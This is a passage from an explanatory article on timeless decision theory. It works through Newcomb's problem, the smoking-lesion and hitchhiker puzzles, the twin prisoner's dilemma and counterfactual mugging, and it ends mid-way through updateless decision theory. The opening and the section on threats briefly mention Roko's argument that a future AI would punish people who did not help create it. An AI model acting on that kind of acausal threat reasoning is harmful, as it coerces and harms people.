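# Timeless decision theory and whether it implies punishing those who did not help create the agent

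## Choices that others have predicted

Timeless decision theory is an account of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out in 2009 and 2010. He designed it for situations in which someone predicts what an agent will do and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. In July 2010, a LessWrong forum user posting as Roko argued that a future artificial agent following the theory would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped create it.

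Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory to try to repair two older theories of choice. His argument for it relies on a few puzzles that those theories seem to get wrong.

### Expected utility and dominance

Decision theory deals with an agent who has several acts open to her and is unsure what state the world is in. A utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she does the act:

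$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s \text{ if } a)\cdot U(a,s)$$

Here $U(a,s)$ is the utility of doing act $a$ in state $s$. The standard rule is to do whatever has the highest expected utility.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing after studying at 1, failing after studying at −8, passing without studying at 5 and failing without studying at −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

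One act dominates another when it gives a better outcome in every possible state of the world, and the dominance principle is to prefer the act that dominates. The principle needs no probabilities, which is much of its appeal, but it is safe only where the states are independent of the acts. It misleads the student because studying affects whether she passes. She would rather have had the free time if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and also if she is going to fail (−2 against −8), so the principle favors not studying, the opposite of the earlier answer.

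The two older theories define "independent" differently here. Causal decision theory recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, so a state counts as independent if the act does nothing to bring it about. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world if you learned you had done it, so a state counts as independent only if the act is no evidence for or against it. The formula above works for both theories, with different readings of the "if". Evidential theorists use the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act, while causal theorists use the probability that the state would have if the agent did the act, holding fixed everything the act can't influence.

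The distinction makes no difference for the student, because studying both causes passing and is a sign of it. Most decisions are like hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy (bringing about a good outcome) and auspiciousness (being a sign of one). It matters in cases where an act is a sign of a good outcome but does not help bring it about.

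### Newcomb's problem

The best-known such case was devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already forecast her choice. If it forecast that she would take only box B, it put the million there; otherwise it left box B empty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces a successor to timeless decision theory using a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this.

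| | Forecast: box B only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On the evidential reckoning, her own choice is strong evidence about what is in the box. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) has the sums written out:

- Box B only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

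So the evidential theorist takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far less than 99% accurate. If the forecast is right with probability $q$, taking one box is worth an expected $1,000,000q$ dollars and taking both is worth $1,000q + 1,001,000(1-q)$. The two are equal at $q = 0.5005$, so one box is better whenever $q$ is above that, which is only slightly better than chance.

The causal theorist uses the same probability $p$ that box B is full for either choice, because her choice can't affect whether it was filled. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p$. Taking both is worth $1,001,000p + 1,000(1-p)$, which comes to $1,000,000p + 1,000$. Taking both is therefore worth \$1,000 more for every value of $p$, so she takes both. This is the dominance argument again, in a case where nothing she does influences the state. She can work out that a predictor who understands her reasoning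 will have left box B empty, and that she will usually get \$1,000. She would add that leaving the \$1,000 behind would have got her nothing.

Schwarz gives another argument for her side, which goes back to Nozick. Suppose a friend of yours helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you richer. The friend will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full. You know the advice before you get it, so you might as well follow it without looking for the signal.

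People who favour taking one box tend to argue that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000, and that getting money was the only aim. Schwarz reports the standard reply that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket is no way to become rich. On this view, one-boxers had better options than two-boxers, but they took $1,000,000 when they could have taken $1,001,000.

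Causal theorists often object that the predictor rewards irrationality. A puzzle can be built that does. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who enriches exactly those people who always pick the act that comes first in the alphabet, and this would not make theirs a good rule. But they deny that Newcomb's predictor is like that, since she bases the payment on what she predicts the agent will do and doesn't care how the agent decides. Anyone can get the money by predictably taking one box. That seems right as a point about fairness, but a causal theorist can accept it and still ask why anyone should leave $1,000 behind once the predictor has gone.

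A precommitment binds an agent in advance to a later act, even if by then she would prefer something else. If the agent can precommit to taking one box before the predictor studies her, causal decision theory favours doing so, because the commitment will cause a favourable forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal theorist who accepts this and agrees that failing to precommit is a mistake, but holds that taking both boxes is still the rational act for someone who has already made that mistake. The philosopher Howard Sobel argued that even if the predictor is infallible, the agent who took one box would have done better with two.

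Not all two-boxers rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal dominance principle is false, offer counterexamples, and defend two-boxing from a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value. Almost everyone Nozick asked about Newcomb's problem thought the right answer was obvious, but they split about evenly over which answer it was. Philosophers have now argued about the problem for more than fifty years without settling it.

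### The chewing-gum case

Evidential decision theorists get rich in Newcomb's problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that this doesn't vindicate their theory, because the success doesn't generalise.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates the problem with an example in which people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A gene causes both the taste for gum and the abscesses. Chewing gum protects slightly against abscesses, so chewers do slightly better than non-chewers both among people who carry the gene and among people who lack it. A causal theorist says that someone who doesn't know whether she carries the gene should chew gum. Evidential theory seems to imply that she should abstain, because learning that she chews would be evidence that she carries the gene.

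Schwarz gives a numerical example with the same structure, with smoking in place of gum. It supposes that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, a story tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s in the hope that people who believed it would go on smoking. Say the agent gets 1 from smoking without cancer, 0 from neither, −9 from smoking with cancer and −10 from cancer without smoking. She thinks cancer is 80% likely if she smokes and 20% likely if she doesn't, purely because of the gene. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. So she gives up something she enjoys without lowering her risk of cancer. On the causal calculation, the chance of cancer is some fixed $p$, so smoking is worth $1 - 10p$, abstaining is worth $-10p$, and smoking is better by 1 whatever $p$ is.

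Defenders of the evidential theory respond with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The gene works by producing a desire to smoke, and the agent can feel whether she has that desire. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes, so the correlation between act and illness disappears and the evidential theory permits her to smoke. This is a fairly good answer for a person who can inspect her own cravings. However, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that versions of the evidential theory that permit smoking because of this defence also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so agents who follow them lose the million that made the theory attractive.

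The theory has another awkward result, due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to show you what is in the opaque box unless you hand over £100,000. Schwarz sets this as an exercise, with a predictor who is right 95% of the time. If you saw the contents, you would take both boxes whatever they were, and that would be a sign that the opaque box was empty. An evidential theorist values not looking and taking one box at £950,000, and looking and taking both at £51,000, and so would pay the £100,000 to avoid seeing the contents.

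Neither older theory straightforwardly allows an agent to take one box and also chew the gum. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper argues that the two cases differ, although in both, something outside the agent's control decides the large prize and she chooses whether to accept a small one. A causal theorist would sign a binding contract to take one box if she were offered it before the predictor made the forecast. She would refuse a contract never to chew gum, even before the illness developed, because signing would not change her genes. By her own standards, then, only the first commitment is worth making. This does not show that taking one box is right for someone who never signed anything.

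### The hitchhiker and the copy

The first of two more puzzles comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take her to the city, on condition that she withdraws $1,000 from a cash machine there and hands it over. The driver can't enforce the payment once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left in the desert costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. The puzzle is whether she should pay once she reaches the city.

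By the time the causal theorist has to decide whether to pay the driver, she is safe and paying will cause nothing she wants, so she doesn't pay. The evidential theorist doesn't pay either, because she already knows she has been rescued, and finding herself $1,000 poorer would just be bad news. Both can foresee this from the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. Both theories fail in this puzzle, which makes it a harder test than Newcomb's problem.

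The second is the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. In the ordinary version, two people who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In this version, the other player is a psychological twin who reasons exactly as the agent does, and both players know this. In Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $1,001,000, and the cooperator gets nothing.

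These are the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A causal theorist defects because her choice can't affect her twin's. Her twin reasons the same way, and they get $1,000 each. An evidential theorist cooperates because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin will too. She gave up gum for the same kind of reason.

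### Threats, offers and credibility

Nobody believes the hitchhiker's promise, and threats can fail for the same reason. A parent driving two quarrelling children to the seaside threatens to drive home if they don't stop. But the parent wants a day at the seaside too, and turning round would spoil it for all of them without undoing the quarrel. So if the children carry on, the parent will keep driving, and children who predict this have no reason to be quiet.

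In the sense that matters for Roko's argument, a threat is a plan to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. An offer is a conditional plan that leaves both sides better off than if they had not dealt with each other. The parent might have promised ice cream in return for a quiet journey, if the quiet was worth more to the parent than the ice cream cost. Either is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the speaker to carry it out. Offers can lack credibility too, because by the time the car reaches the seaside the parent has had the quiet and could save the money. The offer of a lift across the desert fails for the same reason. Roko's agent faces a harder version of the parent's problem, because by the time it exists the people it might punish have already made their choices.

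Precommitment is the usual remedy. Suppose the children's grandmother is driving, and the parent has made her swear to turn round at the next shout and ignore all appeals. The threat is then credible, but only if the children know about her oath. Yudkowsky uses a two-player game from the philosopher Edward McClennen to make the general point that a precommitment gains a player nothing unless the other player knows of it. If the children didn't hear the grandmother swear her oath, they will shout as before and everyone will lose the day out.

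The other side can learn what the agent will do through a contract or an oath, or by predicting it. The driver in the desert does not need a signed agreement, because she can predict whether the person in front of her would pay.

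## How timeless decision theory chooses

To predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, the driver has to work out in the desert roughly what the hitchhiker will later work out in the city. Timeless decision theory starts from cases like this, where the same reasoning happens in two places. If the reasoning really is the same, it gives the same answer in both. Yudkowsky proposes that the agent should weigh her options as though changing her own answer would change the other one too.

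He first described the theory in a 2009 forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which lists starting ideas from which a reader with the right background could rebuild it. The one-sentence version begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and extends this control to every other place where that computation runs or someone simulates it. The 2010 paper gives the longer argument, and both versions rely on an example about arithmetic.

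### Two calculators

Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are each about to multiply 123 by 456. You know the complete physical state of both machines, but you haven't done the multiplication, so you don't know what either will display. If you then learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you can conclude that the one on Venus does too, even before light could have travelled between them.

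This common-sense conclusion conflicts with a rule about causal graphs, which are diagrams with a node for each thing that might vary and arrows from causes to effects. Yudkowsky takes the method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Under the rule, if you know everything that feeds into two events, and neither affects the other, then learning about one tells you nothing more about the other. For example, if someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips and posts them to two planets in sealed envelopes, opening one envelope tells you something new about the other only if you didn't see the roll. The calculators break the rule, because reading the display on Mars still gives you information about the display on Venus even after you have seen everything physical that feeds into both.

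Yudkowsky concludes that the graph leaves out a common factor, the answer to 123 × 456. He adds a node for this unknown answer and draws an arrow from it to each display. The link between the displays is a logical dependence, because both reflect the output of the same computation and neither causes the other.

*Timeless Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong without the extra node using two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that both multiply 678 by 987. You learn that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a 50% chance. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168, and a ticket that pays $100 in that event would be worth $25. But anyone who trusts the calculators expects them to show the same answer, and so wouldn't pay even ten cents for the ticket.

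Yudkowsky holds that a product can have a probability because probabilities measure ignorance, and someone who had to bet on the product before working it out would need one. Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and can't have a probability. Philosophers call uncertainty about what follows from things you already know logical uncertainty. A reasoner who saw every consequence of her beliefs at once would not need the extra node. Yudkowsky claims only that your uncertainty about the product behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, not that the product physically affects the displays. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, you would suspect a fault in the third, just as you would if one of three thermometers in a room disagreed with the other two.

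Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output depends on the numbers it is given. Multiplying 123 by 456 is a computation, which has fixed inputs and therefore only one output. Similarly, two people can follow the same theory of choice but run different computations, because they may know or want different things. Their answers can then differ.

### A node for the agent's own decision

Timeless decision theory also treats a decision as the output of a computation. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Andy whose mind runs on a computer, so experimenters can copy it exactly. At 7 a.m. they copy Andy and his surroundings and put the copy through Newcomb's problem. If the copy takes only box B, they put the million in the real box B. At 8 a.m. Andy himself chooses.

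By then nothing Andy does can affect the box. But if an observer had examined him thoroughly at 7 a.m. and still couldn't tell what he would do, she could find out by looking at the copy, just as she could learn one calculator's answer by looking at the other. So the graph needs a node for the output of Andy's reasoning, with one arrow to what Andy does at 8 a.m. and another to what the copy does. A third arrow goes from the copy's choice to the contents of box B. Yudkowsky calls this a timeless decision diagram. On its own it only assigns probabilities, and he points out that someone could accept it without accepting his rule for choosing.

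Yudkowsky uses it against Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand of these games. Whenever Bob sees a player take one box, he correctly expects the box to be full. On his own turn, he cuts the link and treats the contents as independent of what he does, so he uses a worse graph for himself than for everybody else. To work out what he would get by taking one box, he imagines a world where he takes one box and his copy takes two, although both run the same computation. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 has different values in Mongolia and on Neptune.

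The mistake can cost Bob more than the million. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob assumes his own box B has a 63% chance of being full. He would accept a $100 side bet that pays five to one if the box is full, and he would lose it because he is about to take both boxes. A causal theorist who can foresee that she will take both boxes avoids the side bet, though she still gets only $1,000.

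The timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, so the charge that Bob does is weaker than it first sounds. Her computation has one output, so every option she considers except the one she takes belongs to a world that could not have existed. Yudkowsky concedes this, but says that she doesn't yet know which of her imagined worlds are impossible, whereas Bob can see the contradiction in his. Yudkowsky also gives the causal theorist a decent reply. If an outside force that the predictor didn't know about pressed the "one box" button for Bob, he would get nothing, just as he said, and on his view this is the right way to ask what an act would achieve.

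No experiment can settle the disagreement, since it is about choices nobody makes. Yudkowsky does claim one advantage for the timeless agent. If she tries the other option in a similar game out of curiosity, she gets what she predicted for it, whereas a causal agent who tries taking one box has to change her predictions for that round.

Most predictors don't make exact copies of the agent, but a shortcut may be just as reliable. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the schoolboy Gauss, who worked out that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. If a predictor's shortcut is bound to give the same answer as the agent's own reasoning, the two can share a node. They can do so even if the predictor imagines the agent in a blue room when she is in a green one, as long as the colour doesn't affect her reasoning.

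When a predictor is usually but not always right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's node to the forecast and gives it some chance of error. He calls the reasoning behind this "somewhat ad-hoc", because causal graphs poorly represent how one piece of mathematics bears on another. The theory is therefore clearest for copies and near-perfect predictors. It offers much less guidance on how strong the arrow should be when one person has only a rough idea of how another thinks.

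### The procedure and the formula

The agent goes through the following steps.

1. She draws a causal graph of her situation, including a node for the output of the computation she is running now in order to decide.
2. She fills in what she knows about the starting state of that computation, such as her aims and beliefs. This accounts for influences like genes and upbringing, which affect her choice by settling which computation she runs.
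3. For each act open to her, she sets the node to that act.
4. She carries the change along the arrows to every copy of the computation and every forecast of it, and from there to whatever people do in response.
5. She works out the expected utility of each setting and chooses the act with the highest.

Pearl calls an operation like step 3 an intervention, and Yudkowsky calls it surgery. It differs from observing. Seeing a wet sidewalk gives you reason to think it has been raining, but pouring a bucket of water over the sidewalk doesn't. To represent pouring the water, you delete the arrows that run into "wet" and set that node by hand. This changes the effects of wetness, such as slipperiness, but not its usual causes.

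Causal decision theory performs the surgery on the agent's physical act. Timeless decision theory performs it on the output of her computation, which lies further back and has more arrows leading out of it. In the 2009 post the rule is

$$\underset{a\in A}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{o\in O} U(o)\cdot P\big(\text{this computation yields } a \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; o \;\big|\; \text{rest of universe}\big)$$

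Here $A$ is the set of acts open to the agent, $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, and $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$. The box and arrow, $\Box\!\!\rightarrow$, stand for "if it were so, then", so the expression inside the brackets is the probability that outcome $o$ would follow if surgery set the output of this computation to $a$. The agent takes as given whatever comes after the vertical bar. The sum is the expected utility of each act, and "arg max" picks the act with the largest sum.

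This is the expected utility formula from the last section with a third reading of the "if". "This computation" refers to the calculation that the formula describes, so a fully formal version would need the logician Kurt Gödel's method for letting a formula refer to itself.

The rule tells the agent what to do with a graph but not how to draw one. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* Yudkowsky lists the gaps. He had no general account of computations that depend on other computations, or that reason about other computations without simulating them. In a philosopher's puzzle the story supplies the graph. Outside one, the agent would have to find it herself. The 2010 paper gives the procedure in words and puts off the formal algorithm, because Yudkowsky wanted to add further steps based on Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. (A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to the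 agent once she takes it as settled that she will make it.)

### Taking one box and chewing the gum

In Newcomb's problem, the node for the agent's computation has one arrow to her act and another to the forecast. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the forecast matches whichever setting of the node she considers with probability 0.99. She therefore calculates the same expected values as an evidential decision theorist, and also takes one box. But she treats the forecast as depending on her computation, whereas the evidential theorist treats the act as evidence of what the forecast was.

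The chewing-gum case shows the difference. In Yudkowsky's figures, 89% of carriers of the gene who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of carriers who don't chew. Among people without the gene, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. The causal graph has no arrow from the agent's decision to her genes, so surgery on the decision doesn't change her chance of carrying the gene. Suppose that chance is 50%. Her risk of death is then 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she doesn't. Whatever her chance of carrying the gene, chewing lowers her risk by between 3 and 10 percentage points, so she chews.

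Yudkowsky noticed that gum-chewing couldn't remain a sign of the gene among people who had read the research and reasoned like causal decision theorists, because all of them would chew. To preserve the correlation, he imagines that people without the gene are evidential reasoners, who avoid gum, and that the gene makes its carriers reason differently, which leads them to chew.

A man called Louie doesn't know whether he has the gene, so he doesn't know which of these two computations he is running. The gene determines which one he runs but doesn't affect what either one outputs. If Louie asks what would happen if his reasoning led him to avoid gum, he has to suppose that it would lead everyone who reasons like him to do the same. Carriers would then avoid gum too, so avoiding it would no longer be good news about anyone's genes, and more carriers would die. This way of saving the example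 is slightly contrived, but it does answer the worry that the theory favors acts merely because they would be good news.

### When to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, both players' acts depend on the same node, so whichever act the agent sets it to, both players do. She therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and she cooperates because mutual cooperation is better for her.

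Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, analyze this case with payoffs of 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. They think the causal theorist is wrong to defect, because that reasoning holds one player's act fixed while changing the other's, when the two acts can't differ. They agree with the causal theorist in a similar case: if you could rewrite one agent's code after someone had copied it, you should make it defect, because your edit would not change the copy.

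Few opponents are exact copies. Suppose the payoffs are these, with the agent's own listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | \$10, \$10 | \$0, \$15 |
| Agent defects | \$15, \$0 | \$1, \$1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the other player's choice would match hers, whichever way she set her output. If she cooperates, she gets \$10 when they match and nothing when they don't, which is worth $10p$. If she defects, she gets \$1 when they match and \$15 when they don't, which is worth $p + 15(1-p)$. Cooperating is better when

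$$10p > p + 15(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $24p > 15$, or $p > 0.625$. At exactly 0.625 each choice is worth \$6.25.

The threshold rises as the gain from defecting alone grows relative to what both players lose by defecting together. With Soares and Fallenstein's numbers it is 0.75, which fits their remark that it seems prudent to cooperate with someone who is 90% likely to make the same choice as you. With the million-dollar payoffs from the last section it is 0.5005, the same as the predictor accuracy above which taking one box has the higher expected payoff in Newcomb's problem.

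The $p$ in this sum is how often the other player would match the agent if her computation gave a different answer. Only the part of their resemblance that comes from shared reasoning counts, so a record of people like them usually acting alike doesn't establish $p$. Suppose two brothers both cooperate 80% of the time because their parents brought them up to be generous. If one brother reasons his way to defecting, the other will probably cooperate anyway. The other's choice is a fixed fact for him, as the gene is for Louie, so under the theory he should defect.

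Yudkowsky presents his result as a formal version of "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that rational players in the same position will cooperate because each can see that the other will reach the same conclusion. He claims only that this happens in certain circumstances. The theory does not require its followers to cooperate with everyone, or even with every other follower.

### The hitchhiker who is already in town

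*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* includes Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that the theory solves. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper is more guarded, using the case mainly to answer the complaint that judging an agent on a forecast of her choice is as unfair as rewarding her for believing that the sky is green. In his version, the driver is entirely selfish and wants \$100 for a trip that costs \$20 in food and petrol. This driver doesn't care how passengers think and has reason to pick up only those who will pay.

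Yudkowsky also argues that the predictor needn't be very accurate. Most of us reveal a little of our intentions through our faces and voices. He says that if a stranger's treatment of us depends on our real intentions even by one part in ten thousand, causal decision theory's calculations are slightly wrong.

Yudkowsky does not treat the hitchhiker problem as a clean example, because a driver who judges passengers by outward signs is responding to more than their eventual choice. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely but wrongly believe they will pay. To show the best choices in a clean case, Yudkowsky invents an ideal agent called Gloria, who knows exactly how each decision leads to each payoff and picks the decision with the best payoff. In the hitchhiker problem, Gloria declines to answer unless the driver is a near-perfect predictor.

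Even with a very good predictor, it is debatable whether a timeless agent who has reached the city would pay, because the formula allows two calculations. In the earlier example, the fare is \$1,000, being left in the desert is as bad as losing \$1,000,000, and the driver is right 99% of the time. In one calculation, the agent treats her rescue as depending on her output and recalculates its probability for each setting of the node. If she sets the node to "pay", the driver probably takes her and her expected loss is \$10,990. If she sets it to "refuse", the driver probably leaves her in the desert and her expected loss is \$990,000. So she pays, even though she is already in the city and one of the worlds she compares is one where she isn't.

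Alternatively, she may treat her rescue as fixed because she already knows it happened. She is in the city whether or not she pays, and paying costs \$1,000, so she keeps the money. A driver who foresees this leaves her in the desert.

The phrase "rest of universe" in the formula leaves unclear whether it includes facts that depend on her own output. Yudkowsky's claim to have solved the problem depends on using the calculation in which she works out again whether she is rescued. That is arguably the natural way to do surgery on a graph, since everything downstream of the altered node is supposed to change. But it requires her to reason as if something she can plainly see might be false.

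Yudkowsky is willing to accept such conclusions. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent looks inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take the extra thousand. Under both older theories, someone who sees the million should take the thousand as well, and Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to refuse. Yudkowsky answers in *Timeless Decision Theory* that any agent who could choose her own way of deciding in advance would choose one that refuses, because agents like that find the million. This is a reason to want a theory that refuses the thousand and pays the driver, but it doesn't show that the 2009 formula is such a theory. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has learned the result of a coin toss that never depended on her. Recalculating what follows from her decision doesn't help there, and later theories have her choose a whole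 policy in advance.

### Whether other agents would switch

According to the LessWrong Wiki, the theory grew out of the view that rationality means getting what you want, rather than reasoning in a way that seems intuitively respectable. A causal theorist can object that this assumes Yudkowsky's conclusion, so Yudkowsky also argues from the causal theorist's own premises. He claims that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems if they could.

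An agent who follows causal decision theory and expects Newcomb's predictor to examine her tomorrow would precommit to taking one box if she could. If she could rewrite her own decision procedure, she would add an exception for Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky calls such an agent reflectively inconsistent because she wishes she had a different decision procedure.

Yudkowsky's puzzle for the evidential agent is called Newcomb's Soda. Half the subjects in a trial get a drink that creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half get one that does the same for vanilla. Everyone who had the chocolate drink will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% had the matching drink. When the evidential agent chooses after the drink, she values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate.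 If she could commit herself before the drink arrived, her choice would be no evidence about which drink she would get. Vanilla would then be worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so she would commit to vanilla. A timeless agent eats vanilla without needing to commit beforehand.

Not every problem is a fair test, as the example of the predictor who enriches agents who choose alphabetically showed. Yudkowsky therefore limits his claim to problems he calls decision-determined, where the payoff depends on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on anything else about her, such as how she reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem qualifies in its usual form, but Nozick's original version doesn't quite, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin.

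In some problems in this class, the payoff depends only on acts the agent has actually performed. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can improve on causal decision theory in those problems. Across the wider class, nobody can systematically do better than Gloria. A causal agent who knew that a problem from the wider class was coming, but not which one, would resolve to do whatever Gloria would do.

This is hard to deny, but it is close to true by definition, since Gloria is whoever makes the best decision in every problem where only the decision counts. The substantive claim is that timeless decision theory gives the same answers as Gloria. The agents who are supposed to switch must expect to meet problems of this kind and must not value their present way of deciding for its own sake. A causal agent must also switch before the predictor examines her, because afterwards she sees nothing to gain by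 changing. Yudkowsky says in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that a causal agent would turn herself into a "crippled and inelegant" form of his theory.

A reader of the 2009 post replied with a counterexample. You submit a program to a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against two timeless programs. Each of them has an even chance of meeting the other or meeting yours, and both have access to your program's code. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose you submit a causal program, which will defect. A timeless program calculates that if it cooperates, so will its twin, so cooperating yields 2.5 on average. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and your causal program gets 6, where a timeless program in its place would have gotten 5. Even a timeless agent would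 therefore submit a causal program, and if she had to play in person and could rewrite herself, she would stop being a timeless agent for that game.

Yudkowsky answered that the example falls outside his class of problems. The two timeless programs respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs, so different programs face different payoffs even when they make the same move. He said he had designed the original theory for predictors that respond straightforwardly to the agent's behaviour. He then asked what would happen if the timeless programs decided to defect against anyone who submitted a causal program, to give people a reason to submit something else. The answer depends on which side gets to act first when each is reasoning about the other, and he listed this as an open problem.

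## Choosing whole policies in advance

Besides the tournament, Yudkowsky left open a problem in 2009 that he credited to Vladimir Nesov and that people now call counterfactual mugging. Before tossing a fair coin, a predictor with a reputation for honesty decides what it will do. If the coin lands heads, it will ask you for $1,000. If tails, it will give you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the money.

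Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying loses $1,000 and gains nothing. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this conflict to arise. If it is equally accurate about payers and refusers, being a payer is better in advance whenever that accuracy is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

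A causal decision theorist refuses to pay because paying causes nothing she wants. An evidential decision theorist refuses because she already knows that the coin landed heads. A timeless agent refuses too. Her graph has an arrow from her computation to the forecast, but the forecast matters only if the coin lands tails, and the coin, unlike the hitchhiker's rescue, never depended on her reasoning.

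Yudkowsky thought she should pay. An agent who expected to meet many problems like this would rewrite herself to pay, just as she would for Newcomb's problem. But he admitted he had no general theory that gives this answer. It seemed to him that the agent wants to decide as if she didn't know how the coin had landed, but he had no good formal way to make a decision in one state of knowledge depend on what she would have decided in another.

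His argument from rewriting doesn't quite cover the hard case of someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed and will never play again.

The figure of $499,500 also assumes that this was the only game she might have faced, which one of Yudkowsky's readers questioned. Suppose the predictor had first tossed another coin to decide whether to play this game, and would otherwise have taken $1,000,000 from anyone it expected to pay in it. Being someone who pays would then have an expected value of −$250,250 before either toss. So an agent who reasons from before the toss must consider all the games she might have faced and how likely each was.

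### Updateless decision theory

To update is to revise your probabilities when you learn something. When the agent sees heads, her probability for tails drops from 0.5 to 0, so she leaves the million out of her calculation. The probabilities she had before learning anything are her prior. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed an agent that keeps using its prior, an idea that became known as updateless decision theory.

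Dai describes the agent as a piece of code that receives a string containing all its memories and everything it senses, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs this code. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, it has a list of possible world programs and a probability for each.

1. For each output it could return, it works out how every program on the list would run if its code returned that output for the string it has received. This includes any part of a program that uses different code but is logically bound to give the same answer.
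2. It weights the utility of each way things could run by its probability, and adds them up.
3. It returns the output with the highest total.

The agent never excludes a world just because the string rules it out. It can ignore worlds that its output doesn't affect, since they add the same amount to every total.

Dai works through counterfactual mugging with smaller sums. The agent starts with $100, the predictor asks for $100 on heads, and the prize on tails is $10,000. If the agent pays, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. So it pays, as long as it thinks the predictor is accurate enough.

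An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance still responds to evidence, because the policy can give different answers for different observations. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it gets a score that rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. After one red draw, the agent therefore says 4/9, the same answer an agent that updated on the draw would give.

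Updating makes a difference only when the agent's action in the situation she observes affects outcomes in situations she has ruled out. There is no such effect in the urn example, but there is in counterfactual mugging, because if the coin lands tails, the predictor acts on a forecast of what she would do on heads.

Dai's 2009 agent picks the best output for the string it has received. He soon revised the theory so that the agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an act for each thing it might observe:

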